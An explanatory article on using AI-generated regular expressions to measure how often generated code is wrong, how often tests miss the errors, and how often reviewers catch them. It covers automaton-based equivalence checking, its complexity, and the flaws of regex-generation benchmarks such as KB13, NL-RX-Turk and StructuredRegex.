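# Generated regular expressions as a test case for checking AI-written code

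## What a regular expression is, and what makes a generated one wrong

A regular expression, or regex, is a short pattern that describes a set of strings (sequences of characters). Programmers use regexes to search text and to check input, such as whether a form field holds a plausible postcode or a date. All mainstream programming languages support them, and Siddiq, Zhang and Santos report in *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* that 30 to 40% of software projects use them. The notation is terse and easy to get wrong, and developers now often have a language model write it.

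Software can often decide exactly whether two regexes describe the same set of strings, a comparison that isn't possible for most code. This means it can prove a model's regex wrong even when the regex passes every test. Generated regexes could therefore be used to measure three things that are hard to measure elsewhere: how often AI-written code is wrong, how often wrong code passes the tests, and how often a person or AI model checking the code catches the error.

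### Two regexes for a date

In September 2025 researchers at Brown University asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a regex to check whether a string in the form dd-mm-yyyy (day, month, year) is a valid date. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, print the answer:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

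In a regular expression, a literal, such as `0` or the hyphen, stands for itself. Square brackets hold a character class, which matches any one of the characters listed, so `[1-9]` matches a single digit from 1 to 9. The shorthand `\d` matches any digit. Braces give a number of repetitions, so `\d{4}` matches four digits. The symbol `*` means zero or more of whatever comes before it, `+` means one or more, and `?` means zero or one. The vertical bar is alternation, a choice between patterns, so `0[1-9]|1[0-2]` matches 01 to 09 and 10 to 12. Parentheses group parts of a pattern. The marks `^` and `$` are anchors, which tie the pattern to the start and end of the string without matching any character.

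Read this way, the regex describes a number from 01 to 12, a hyphen, a number from 01 to 31, a hyphen and four digits. The month comes first, so the regex rejects 25-12-2024, which is Christmas Day in the requested format, and accepts 12-25-2024. GPT-5 warned only that the regex checked the date's structure and not whether the day exists in that month. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, written in the requested format, the regex accepts the 144 whose day is 12 or lower, so a developer who tried it on 05-03-2024 would not notice the error.

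A follow-up request for a regex that also checks validity produced a much longer pattern, which the same paper prints in full. The day now comes first, and after an opening `^` the regex offers a choice of four branches:

- for the 31st, `31-`, then one of the seven months that have 31 days, then a year;
- for the 29th and 30th, `29|30-`, then any month except February, then a year;
- for 29 February, `29-02-`, then a pattern meant to cover leap years;
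- for all other days, `0[1-9]|1\d|2[0-8]-`, then any month, then a year.

The regex goes wrong because alternation (`|`) binds more loosely than any other operator. The branch that starts `29|30-` matches either the bare string "29" or 30 followed by a month and a year, although it looks like "29 or 30, then a month and a year". The last branch has the same mistake. As a result, the regex accepts "29", "05" and "15" as complete dates and rejects 05-03-2024 and 29-03-2024. A separate mistake in the leap-year branch makes it reject 29-02-2000, a real date, because the only years ending in 00 that the branch allows are 0000, 4000 and 8000. In a non-leap year, the regex rejects 239 of the 365 valid dates.

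Prasad and colleagues doubt that a developer could inspect a pattern this complex and tell whether it is correct. They are surely right, even though the request was only for a pattern that matches a date.

### Matching, and the language of a regex

Those counts are for full matches, in which the whole string has to fit the pattern. Many programs instead use partial matches, in which the pattern can occur anywhere in the string. The regex `[A-Z][a-z]+` (a capital followed by small letters) partially matches `strFirstName` because the string contains `First`, but it does not fully match it.

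The difference between full and partial matching matters for the longer date regex, which begins with `^` but has no closing `$`. Under partial matching, only the beginning of the string has to fit, so the regex now accepts 05-03-2024, which starts with 05, along with every other valid date. But it also accepts "29 bananas" and 29-02-2023, which is not a real date. The regex is wrong under both conventions, in nearly opposite ways, and anyone comparing two regexes has to choose a convention first.

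The language of a regex is the set of all strings the regex accepts. In the notation that goes back to the mathematician Stephen Kleene, three operations build up every language from single characters, as Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of research on slow regexes, set out. Writing L(R) for the language of a regex R:

- L(R₁|R₂) is the union of L(R₁) and L(R₂).
- L(R₁R₂) holds every string made of a member of L(R₁) followed by a member of L(R₂).
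- L(R\*) holds every string made by joining any number of members of L(R), including none.

A classical regex needs only these. Character classes, `+` and `{4}` are abbreviations that expand into them, as `[A-C]` expands into `A|B|C`, so both date regexes are classical. Two regexes are equivalent if they have the same language, however different they look. If they are not equivalent, there is at least one distinguishing string, which one regex accepts and the other rejects. There may be only one, as with `a*` and `a+`, which differ only on the empty string.

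Extended regexes add features such as backreferences and lookaround to the classical operators. A backreference matches a repeat of text already matched, so `(\w+) \1` finds a doubled word such as "the the". Lookaround checks the text before or after a position without consuming it. Finite automata, the machines that make exact comparison possible, cannot model these features directly. This limitation affects few regexes in practice. *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026), a benchmark that leaves out both features for this reason, cites large surveys of real software in which fewer than 5% of regexes use them.

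A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It reads a string one character at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. In a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, each character leads from each state to exactly one next state. The month pattern `0[1-9]|1[0-2]` needs five states: the start, "has read 0", "has read 1", "has read a complete month", and a dead end for everything else. From "has read 1", the digits 0, 1 and 2 lead to the complete month, and any other character leads to the dead end. Every classical regex has a DFA, and equivalent regexes have the same smallest DFA, so software can check whether two regexes are equivalent by comparing their smallest DFAs.

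Most programming languages have not traditionally matched strings this way. Their regex engine, the component that does the matching, is often a backtracking engine, which tries one way of matching and, if that fails, returns to its last choice and tries another. Given `a*ab` and the string "aaab", it first matches `a*` to all three a's. That leaves no a for the next part of the pattern, so it goes back, matches `a*` to only two a's, and succeeds. Backreferences and lookaround are easy to add to this design, but on some regexes the engine can take a very long time to reject a string. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that engine maintainers long accepted this drawback in return.

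### Four kinds of fault

A generated regex may fail to compile, for instance because a closing parenthesis is missing. This is the least dangerous fault, since the program reports it at once.

A generated regular expression may compile but still fail its tests, a list of strings it should accept or reject. GPT-5's shorter date regex fails any test suite that includes 25-12-2024.

Suppose instead that the suite contains only 05-03-2024, which the regex should accept, and 45-03-2024 and "hello", which it should reject. The same regex now has a subtle error, meaning that it passes the supplied tests but is not equivalent to the reference regex, which a benchmark treats as the right answer. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on the tests as much as on the regex.

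Finally, a regex can accept the right strings and still do harm. The regexes `^(a+)+$` and `^a+$` both accept strings of one or more a's and nothing else, so no test of what they accept can tell them apart. But the first can stall a backtracking engine when it is given a long run of a's followed by a different character. Stalling a program this way is called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS. Siddiq, Zhang and Santos worry that developers will only check a generated regex against its tests, and they cite a survey in which only 38% of developers knew about ReDoS.

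Software can check for each of these faults. The framework in *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval* (Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks for all of them. It compiles each generated regex, runs it on lists of strings it should and should not match, compares its smallest DFA with that of the reference regex, and passes it to two ReDoS checkers, which search for an input that makes the regex stall.

They also point to a weakness in the third check. Suppose a user asks for a regex that detects an IP address, meaning only the older IPv4 kind, and the model writes one that accepts both IPv4 and IPv6. The regex fits the request but isn't equivalent to the reference. By the definition above, it may count as a subtle error, although the fault lies with the request. Prasad and colleagues give a harder case, a regex for the countries of "North America", because people disagree about which countries belong. A known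 right answer is therefore right only relative to a reference, and the reference is a fair test only to the extent that the description that goes with it is precise.

### Error rate, subtle error rate and detection rate

The error rate is the share of generated regexes that are wrong, meaning that they do not compile or are not equivalent to the reference. A correct but slow regex does not count as wrong.

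The subtle error rate measures how often regexes pass their tests but are still wrong. The rate depends on the denominator. If a model writes 100 regexes, 60 pass the tests, and 15 of those 60 are not equivalent to the reference, the rate is 15% of all the regexes written but 25% of those that passed. The 25% rate is the relevant one for a developer who discards every regex that fails a test.

The overseer is the person or AI model that judges whether the code is right. The overseer's detection rate is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an overseer that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

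Some models reject nearly all faulty code but also reject much of the correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 language models a specification and one hardware module at a time, drawn from 114 pairs of a correct and a faulty module, and asked whether the module was correct. Eleven of the twelve passed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 passed fewer faulty modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%), so a table of detection rates alone would rank it higher, but it rejected 59% of the correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2%.

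All three quantities depend on knowing the right answer. Without it, nobody can count the errors. The subtle errors are by definition the ones the tests miss, so finding them takes a stronger check. An overseer's verdict can only be scored against a correct label. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of modules and found that in six of them the "faulty" module behaved the same as the correct one and had failed its tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the models had apparently missed.

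### Why right answers are scarce for ordinary code

Most software is treated as correct if it passes its tests. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a paper on how to compare program-repair tools, points out that tests can show that a patch (a change meant to fix a bug) is wrong, but passing them does not show that it is correct. Researchers have kept adding tests and finding more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that EvalPlus gave two standard coding benchmarks 80 times more tests in 2023, and that added tests later exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects.

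The gap remains large for strong models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted selection from that benchmark. The model's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. An AI auditor then looked for new tests that the known correct patch would pass but the model's patch would fail. Only 58.2% of tasks survived this audit, which means nearly a third of the patches that had passed the hidden tests failed a new one.

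Even that figure depends on treating the reference patch as the standard, and a patch that differs from the reference is not always wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit in which human judges examined 77 patches that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The number left undecided is the most informative of these figures, because people had examined those patches by hand and had a reference solution to compare them with.

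Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI gave up the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because, when it audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended instead, are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

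Formal verification can prove mathematically that code meets a precise specification, but somebody has to write the specification. Ma and colleagues produced specifications for all 500 tasks by starting from patches already known to be correct. When the model had to write specifications without that help, only 56% passed an audit. Most of the rest failed because they covered too little of what the task required. A proof also can't establish that a specification captures what the person wanted.

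A reference regex may itself fail to express what people meant, as the IP address example shows. Once people agree that the reference is correct, a generated classical regex is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, software can produce a string that proves it.

No published study appears to measure the error rate, the subtle error rate and the detection rate on one set of generated regexes. Siddiq and colleagues report test results, equivalence and ReDoS for the same generated regexes, which covers errors and how far tests miss them, but their experiment has no overseer. Hahn and Han count the regexes that do not parse and those that parse but are not equivalent to the target, but they use no test suite, so their counts don't show which errors would pass tests. They call regexes an "exceptionally well-suited testbed", though for the symbolic reasoning of models and not for the people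 or models who check the output. Prasad and colleagues measured how well people choose among candidate regexes, but the researchers wrote some of the candidates themselves to capture common mistakes, so the results give no error rate for any model. *RegexPSPACE* (2025) tests whether models can decide equivalence, which an overseer could use, but this is a different task from judging a regex against a description in English.

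## How software decides whether two regexes mean the same

Together, all the distinguishing strings of two regexes R₁ and R₂ form the symmetric difference of their languages:

(L(R₁) − L(R₂)) ∪ (L(R₂) − L(R₁))

The minus sign means "without", so the left half holds the strings that only R₁ accepts and the right half those that only R₂ accepts. The regexes are equivalent if the whole set is empty. Trying strings one by one can find a member of the set but can't prove that the set is empty, because there are infinitely many strings. Finite automata solve this problem by reducing all possible strings to a finite number of cases.

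### The procedure

The textbook method has four steps.

1. Turn each regex into a nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA. In an NFA a character may lead from one state to several next states or to none, and the machine may also make "empty moves", which change the state without reading anything. It accepts a string if at least one route ends in an accepting state. A construction that Ken Thompson published in 1968 makes a small piece of machine for each character and operator and joins the pieces, so the NFA grows only in proportion to the regex.
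2. Turn each NFA into a DFA by the subset construction. Each state of the DFA stands for the set of NFA states that the characters read so far could have led to. It accepts if that set includes an accepting NFA state.
3. Combine the two DFAs into a product, a machine that runs both on the same string. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each DFA.
4. Search the product outward from the pair of start states, nearest pairs first, for a pair in which exactly one of the two states accepts. If the search reaches no such pair, the regexes are equivalent. If it does reach one, the characters along the path spell a distinguishing string, and no shorter one exists.

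The search always ends because two DFAs with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states. A shortest path never visits a pair twice, so the shortest distinguishing string has fewer than m × n characters.

### `a*b*` against `(a|b)*`

The regex `a*b*` describes any number of a's followed by any number of b's. Its NFA needs only two states. State 1 loops on a, state 2 loops on b and accepts, and an empty move leads from 1 to 2.

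Before reading anything, this NFA could be in state 1 or state 2, so the DFA starts in state A, the set {1, 2}. Reading an a leaves it there, while reading a b rules out state 1 and leads to state B, the set {2}. From B, another b changes nothing, but an a leads to state C, the empty set, which is a dead end, because state 2 has no move for a. Only A and B accept.

The regex `(a|b)*` accepts every string of a's and b's. Its smallest DFA has a single accepting state, U, that loops on both characters. The product therefore has three pairs:

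| Pair | After an a | After a b | Which DFA accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, U) | (A, U) | (B, U) | both |
| (B, U) | (C, U) | (B, U) | both |
| (C, U) | (C, U) | (C, U) | only the second |

The search starts at (A, U), where both regexes accept. After one character, the only new pair is (B, U), reached by b, and both accept there too. From (B, U), an a leads to (C, U), where only `(a|b)*` accepts, so the shortest distinguishing string is "ba".

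Suppose a developer wanted `(a|b)*`, received `a*b*`, and tested it on the empty string, "a", "b", "ab" and "aabb". Both regexes accept all five, so the error is subtle in the sense defined earlier. It is also large, since `a*b*` accepts only 11 of the 1,024 strings of ten a's and b's, while `(a|b)*` accepts them all. The tests miss the difference only because no test string has a b before an a. Testing all seven strings of up to two characters would have exposed it, which the bound above guarantees because the product has three pairs.

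Adding an outer star, to give `(a*b*)*`, changes the result. The star adds an empty move from state 2 back to state 1, so the DFA stays in {1, 2} whatever it reads. Its product with the DFA for `(a|b)*` then has a single pair of states, both accepting, so the two regexes are equivalent.

### Two other routes to the answer

Software can also compare the smallest DFA for each regex, as Siddiq and colleagues' framework does, instead of building a product automaton. It shrinks each DFA by merging any two states from which exactly the same continuations lead to acceptance. The smallest DFA for `a*b*` has three states and the smallest for `(a|b)*` has one, so the two regexes are not equivalent. This method shows whether two regexes match the same strings, but finding a string that only one of them matches takes a further search.

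Other tools work directly on the regexes, using derivatives, which Janusz Brzozowski introduced in 1964. The derivative of a regex with respect to a character is a regex for whatever may follow that character. The derivative of `a*b*` by b is `b*`, and the derivative of `b*` by a is the empty language. `(a|b)*` is its own derivative by either character. So after "ba", `a*b*` can no longer accept, while `(a|b)*` still does, as in the product.

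Veanes and Bjorner (2026) added an equivalence check of this kind to Z3, Microsoft's automated theorem prover, in June 2026. Their code forms an expression for the symmetric difference of the two regexes and repeatedly takes derivatives. If any result accepts the empty string, the regexes differ. The code also keeps track of the pairs it has covered, and if it runs out of new ones without finding a difference, the regexes are equivalent. They tested it on `(a|b)*` and `(a*b*)*`, which are equivalent, and on `a*` and `(a|b)*`, which are not. If the search reaches 50,000 steps, it stops and returns "undecided", so the check can fail to answer a question that is decidable in principle.

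### How expensive the check can be

The subset construction is the step in the textbook method that can take exponential time and memory, because an NFA with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states and some regexes need a large share of them. For example, `(a|b)*a(a|b){9}` accepts the strings of a's and b's whose tenth character from the end is an a. A DFA reads the string once, and any character could be the last, so it needs a separate state for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten characters. Changing the 9 to 19 raises the number of states to over a million.

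Another method might avoid building the DFA, but it would probably still be slow in the worst case, because regex equivalence is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. *A Regex Minimization Benchmark* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2026) defines a problem as PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in the better-known class NP.

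The result comes from work by Larry Stockmeyer and his doctoral adviser, Albert Meyer, in the early 1970s. Showing that equivalence is in PSPACE is the easier half. A program can guess a distinguishing string one character at a time, storing only the current set of states for each NFA, without building a DFA. A general theorem shows that the same can be done without guessing, using modestly more memory.

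For the harder half, Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, *The Complexity of Decision Problems in Automata Theory and Logic*, represents the whole run of a machine with limited memory as one long string, with a snapshot of the memory after every step. Stockmeyer then constructs a regex that matches every string that is *not* a successful run. Such a string starts incorrectly, ends incorrectly, or contains an incorrect step. He illustrates this with strings of 0s and 1s that don't have the form 0101…01, which begin with 1, end with 0, or contain 00 or 11.

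For a real machine, "moves wrong" means that a symbol in one snapshot doesn't follow from the symbols around the same place in the previous snapshot. Classical operators can express this because the two places are always the same distance apart. The finished regex accepts every string if and only if the machine has no successful run. A fast way to check whether a regex accepts every string would therefore give a fast way to solve any problem in PSPACE. Stockmeyer called this strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists. Nobody has proved that, because nobody has ruled out that all PSPACE problems have fast solutions.

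The construction also shows how badly testing can fail. Such a regex matches every string except complete records of successful runs, and a run can take exponentially many steps. The shortest string that distinguishes it from a regex matching everything can therefore be exponentially longer than the regex itself.

The notation programmers use makes the worst case even worse. Stockmeyer and Meyer also studied regexes with a squaring operator, which stands for writing a pattern twice in a row. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, gives the example of a 0 squared seven times, which describes a row of 128 zeros. With squaring, a short regex can describe an exponentially long distance between matching places in two snapshots. Checking equivalence then provably needs exponential memory on some inputs, so no polynomial-time method can exist. Braces in everyday regexes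 can also express squaring, as in `((a{2}){2}){2}`. Stockmeyer showed that if a notation also allows complement, an operator for "every string except these", the resources needed outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Why ordinary regexes are manageable

Measurements suggest that DFAs rarely explode in size, although McClurg, Vossen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Regular Expressions via Rewrite-Guided Synthesis*, give that risk as the reason regex engines seldom convert patterns to DFAs. Davis, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Regex Generalizability And Its Implications*, analysed 537,806 regexes from 193,524 open-source projects in eight programming languages. The median regex was 15 to 20 characters long, and the median NFA had between 7 states (in Java) and 14 (in Ruby). For 90% of the regexes in every language, the DFA had at most about 2.5 to 3.75 times as many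 states as the NFA. Three quarters of the Java regexes had DFAs of ten states or fewer, and comparing two DFAs of that size means searching at most 100 pairs of states.

These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because Davis and colleagues left out regexes whose automata took more than five seconds to build, and those automata are the most likely to become too large to handle. But a researcher who needs each comparison only once can wait longer than five seconds, and could therefore still compare some of the excluded regexes.

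Software handles large alphabets by grouping characters that behave alike. Without this grouping, a DFA for UTF-16, a common way to store text, would need a transition from every state for each of 65,536 code units. *symbolic derivatives and the rust rewrite of RE#*, a blog post by a developer of regex software, gives the example of the regex `abc`, which distinguishes only four groups: a, b, c and everything else.

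Jin and colleagues ran such comparisons in bulk to build a set of more than a million regexes, each paired with its shortest equivalent. They first grouped a huge pool of regexes by which sample strings each one accepted, since two regexes that differ on even one string are not equivalent. They then ran the DFA comparison only on regexes that agreed on all the samples. The regexes were small, with an alphabet of four letters and at most three levels of nested operators, so the work shows that the check scales to many regexes but not whether it scales to long ones.

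The checker is itself software and may have bugs. Davis and colleagues had to fix several in Microsoft's Automata library before they could use it, and the change to Z3 lists Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool, as a co-author. If a checker reports that two regexes differ and gives a distinguishing string, anyone can easily confirm the result by running that string through both. A verdict of "equivalent" can't be confirmed this way, but some checkers have mathematical proofs of correctness. Nipkow and Traytel (2014), in *Regex Equivalence*, verified a framework that covers five published procedures. The procedure in *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) instead writes out a proof of equivalence for a separate program to validate.

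### Backreferences and lookaround

The regex `^([ab]*)\1$` uses a backreference to accept any string of a's and b's whose two halves are identical, such as "abbabb". No finite automaton can do this, because it would need a different state for every possible first half, and there are infinitely many. The language is therefore not regular, meaning that no classical regex describes it, and the procedure fails at its first step.

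Freydenberger (2011) proved in *Extended Regular Expressions* that equivalence is undecidable for regexes with backreferences, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every pair and always finish. This holds even if the backreferences repeat the text of only one group in the regex.

The proof again builds a regex that matches every string except the successful runs of a machine, but this time the machine has unlimited memory. Its snapshots can grow, so matching places no longer lie a fixed distance apart. Freydenberger therefore treats the memory to the left and right of the machine's current position as two binary numbers and writes each as a row of zeros of the corresponding length. When the machine moves one cell, one number halves and the other doubles, give or take a final digit. A backreference can repeat a captured row of zeros of any length, so the regex can detect a row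 of the wrong length. The resulting regex accepts every string if and only if the machine never halts on any input, and no program can decide that for all machines. Freydenberger notes that the result applies to the regexes of real languages such as Perl and Python.

Because equivalence is undecidable for regexes with backreferences, software has no general way to prove a generated one right, but it can still prove one wrong. Matching a single string against such a regex can be slow, since the problem is NP-complete according to *Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2019), but it always finishes. A program that tries longer and longer strings will therefore eventually find one that distinguishes the two regexes if such a string exists, and will run forever if they are equivalent.

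Some regexes with backreferences still describe regular languages. For example, `^[ab]*([ab]+)\1[ab]*$` accepts strings of a's and b's in which some piece occurs twice in a row. Every string of a's and b's with four or more characters contains such a repeat, so the regex accepts all but seven of these strings, and a classical regex could accept the same set. Freydenberger proved that no program can reliably recognize these cases either.

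Lookaround is much less of a problem. In the regex `^(?=.*[0-9])[a-z0-9]{8,}$`, the main pattern matches strings of at least eight lower-case letters and digits, and the lookahead `(?=.*[0-9])` requires at least one digit. Both conditions apply to the same text, so the product construction can handle them by accepting a pair of states only if both states accept. For a negative condition such as "contains no digit", the software swaps the accepting and rejecting states of the DFA for "contains a digit". Regexes with lookaround but no backreferences still describe only regular languages, although lookaround can make the automata much larger.

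Davis and colleagues class both lookaround and backreferences as non-regular. In theory only backreferences are, but their tool could not build an automaton for either. *RE#* (Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits, 2024) presents a newer matcher that supports lookaround, intersection and complement, and uses derivatives instead of backtracking. *Regex Decision Procedures in Extended RE#* (Varatalu, Veanes and colleagues, 2025) adds decision procedures for an extended version of the same framework. On existing benchmarks its solver was the fastest to date, often by orders of magnitude, though it handles only problems with a single unknown string.

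In Davis and colleagues' corpus, the share of regexes that used backreferences or lookaround ranged from 2.3% in Perl to 4.3% in JavaScript. A study that excluded these regexes would lose few of its samples, provided that AI-written regexes resemble the ones people had published by 2019.

### Settling the question first

The longer date regex showed that a comparison needs a matching convention, and it also needs a dialect. In the worked example, the convention alone decides the verdict. `a*b*` and `(a|b)*` differ on nearly every long string under full matching, but they are equivalent under partial matching, because each can match the empty string inside any string and therefore accepts every string.

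A tool built for full matches can also compare partial matches if the user pads the regexes first. `R` becomes `.*R.*` and `^R` becomes `R.*`, where the dot stands for any character, including a line break. The meaning of the end anchor, `$`, depends on the language. In Python it also matches just before a final line break, so `^[0-9]{4}$` accepts "2024" followed by a line break. JavaScript rejects that string by default.

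The meaning of a character class can also depend on the programming language. `\d` and `[0-9]` are equivalent in JavaScript, but in Python `\d` by default also matches digits from other scripts, so `\d{4}` matches the year 2024 written in Arabic-Indic numerals and `[0-9]{4}` does not. A benchmark whose reference regex uses `[0-9]` would then mark `\d` as wrong, though few people who asked for "four digits" would agree.

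Davis and colleagues had to translate regexes from eight languages into Microsoft's .NET dialect before their library could parse them. For example, Python writes a named group as `(?P<name>A)`, while .NET writes it as `(?<name>A)`. Some languages treat braces around anything but numbers as ordinary characters, so the researchers had to escape those braces for .NET. They converted at least 95% of the regexes from each language. One of their substitutions replaced a flag for Unicode support with a flag that ignores upper and lower case. This did no harm in a study that counted features, but it would change the answer in an equivalence check.

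Capture groups are simpler. Parentheses that only record part of the match for the program to use later do not affect which strings the regex accepts, so an equivalence tool can ignore them.

### What equivalence leaves out

Ignoring the groups means ignoring what they capture, but many programs use a regex to extract parts of a string as well as to check it. In an April talk, Pit-Claudel (2026) gave the example of a regex that splits an e-mail address into user, domain and extension. If the regex uses `.+` for the domain, which takes as much text as it can, it splits "cpc@csail.mit.edu" into "cpc", "csail.mit" and "edu". With `.+?`, which takes as little as it can, the last two parts become "csail" and "mit.edu". Both versions accept the same strings, so an equivalence check passes either one, even if the program needs the other split.

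The check also doesn't measure running time, as `^(a+)+$` and `^a+$` showed. McClurg and colleagues discuss three patterns that match the same strings at very different speeds. On a run of a's followed by a b, a standard backtracking engine takes linear time for `a*`, quadratic time for `a*a*` and exponential time for `(a*)*`. The time for `a*a*` is quadratic because the engine tries every way of dividing the a's between the two halves.

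An equivalence check returns only yes or no, so a regex that is wrong on one string gets the same result as one that is wrong on nearly every string. Telling them apart requires a measure of similarity.

Equivalence also doesn't measure whether people can read a regex. The regex `a|b|c|d|e|d|c|b|a` is equivalent to `[a-e]`, and a pattern that fills a page can be equivalent to one that fits on a line. Software can't easily shorten the longer one. Finding the smallest DFA equivalent to a given DFA takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest regex equivalent to a given regex is another PSPACE-complete problem, as Jin and colleagues point out.

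## Benchmarks that pair a description with a reference regex

An equivalence check needs a reference regex. Benchmarks for regex generation supply one by pairing each English description with a regex that counts as the right answer. The first dates from 2013. Accuracy figures from before 2025 mostly come from small models trained only for this task, so they are no guide to how current language models perform. The datasets matter more, because they show how far a reference regex can be from what a user wanted.

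### KB13: queries from crowd workers, regexes from programmers

Kushman and Barzilay built the dataset now known as KB13 for their 2013 paper, *Using Semantic Unification to Generate Regular Expressions from Natural Language*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to invent queries that pick out some of the lines in a file, and hired programmers to write a regex for each query. This gave 824 pairs, such as "three letter word starting with 'X'" and `\bX[A-Za-z]{2}\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word. The dataset's regex notation also includes `&` for "matches both" and `~` for "does not match", both of which a DFA can handle.

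Their system, Semantic-Unify, learned which phrases go with which pieces of regex. Its answer was equivalent to the reference for 65.5% of queries. They also used the equivalence check in training, to recognize correct answers that looked different from the programmer's. When they instead accepted any regex that classified ten example strings correctly, accuracy fell to 52.3%, presumably because the system learned from wrong regexes that passed this test.

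In *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) point out that only 45% of the regexes in KB13 are unique. Many test answers therefore also appear in the training data, which makes the benchmark easier than it looks. A program that copied the regex of the most similar training description got 48.5% right.

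### NL-RX-Turk: regexes from a grammar

Locascio and colleagues wanted far more data. Few crowd workers can write regexes, so the researchers wrote a small grammar in which each rule produces a piece of regex and a matching piece of English. They applied the rules at random to generate 10,000 regexes with stilted descriptions, which Mechanical Turk workers then paraphrased. For example, the grammar paired `~(\b([A-Z])(.*)\b)` with "lines not words with starting with a capital letter", and a worker changed this to "lines that do not contain words that begin with a capital letter".

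The paper gives this pair as an example, but the regex does not fit the worker's sentence. Under full matching, which the grammar assumes, it rejects only lines whose *first* word begins with a capital, so it accepts "the Cat". A model that followed the sentence correctly would therefore be marked wrong.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sketch-Driven Regular Expression Generation from Natural Language and Examples*, found that about 15% of the randomly generated references also have a more basic flaw: they match no string. One description asks for lines with words containing a vowel and a number, but the reference requires a single character to be both. Scoring against that reference marks a regex that finds "a1" as wrong and accepts any regex that matches nothing.

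Another description reads "lines with 'dog' or without 'truck', at least 7 times", and its reference is `((dog)|(~(truck))){7,}`. This accepts every string, even "truck", which splits into "t", "ruck" and five empty strings that each match `~(truck)`. Ye and colleagues' system answered `(dog)|(~(truck))`, which accepts everything except "truck", and the answer counted as wrong because of that one string. It is hard to imagine a use for either regex.

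### StructuredRegex: descriptions written from diagrams

Real requests are harder. In the same 2019 paper, Ye and colleagues collected 62 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, each with a description and some strings to accept and reject. A neural network trained on NL-RX-Turk and then adapted to these posts solved none of them. The collection still leaves out some common requests, because they skipped posts that relied on concepts such as months or on a visual format such as "AB-XX-XX". They would therefore have skipped the date request that GPT-5 got wrong.

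*Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the StructuredRegex dataset. Its 1,200 regexes come from a grammar with three templates modelled on Stack Overflow posts: several conditions on one string, a sequence of parts, and a list of fields with a separator between them. To avoid stilted English, the researchers showed crowd workers a diagram of each regex and asked them to describe it. Each worker also had to supply a string that should match, and the researchers discarded the description if the reference regex rejected that string.

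| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the regexes | Average words per description | Average regex size (operators and symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB13 | 824 | hired programmers | 8 | 5 |
| NL-RX-Turk | 10,000 | grammar | 12 | 5 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 62 | real requests | 25 | 13 |
| StructuredRegex | 3,520 | grammar | 33 | 15 |

StructuredRegex's freer English made its descriptions more ambiguous. In a manual analysis, the researchers found clear ambiguity in 20.6% of them, compared with 2.3% in NL-RX-Turk. For example, "The sequence starts with a letter followed by 2 numbers" could describe the whole string or only its beginning. The reference regex uses the first meaning, and adding "a123" as an example of a string to reject makes this clear.

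The researchers estimated that a person given both the description and the examples would match the reference regex about 90% of the time. The paper's first author scored 95% on 100 tasks, but knew what kind of regex the grammar tends to produce. Some of the remaining tasks have descriptions that leave out part of the regex or contain a mistake, so a model could score 100% only by guessing some answers correctly.

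### Accuracy up to 2023

The usual measure was DFA-EQ@1, the share of tasks for which a system's first answer is equivalent to the reference. *InfeRE* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared its system with earlier ones on the two older datasets. The StructuredRegex figures come from the 2020 paper, which used its own version of Deep-Regex, the neural network that Locascio and colleagues introduced.

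| System | KB13 | NL-RX-Turk | StructuredRegex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-Unify (2013) | 65.5% | 38.6% | 1.8% |
| Deep-Regex (2016) | 65.6% | 58.2% | 24.5% |
| SemRegex (2018) | 78.2% | 62.3% | – |
| InfeRE (2023) | 82.5% | 69.2% | – |

Deep-Regex scored 88.7% on NL-RX-Turk's regexes when given the English descriptions generated by the grammar, 30 points more than when given the human paraphrases. Some of the difference must come from the variety of human wording, and some probably comes from paraphrases that don't describe their regex correctly.

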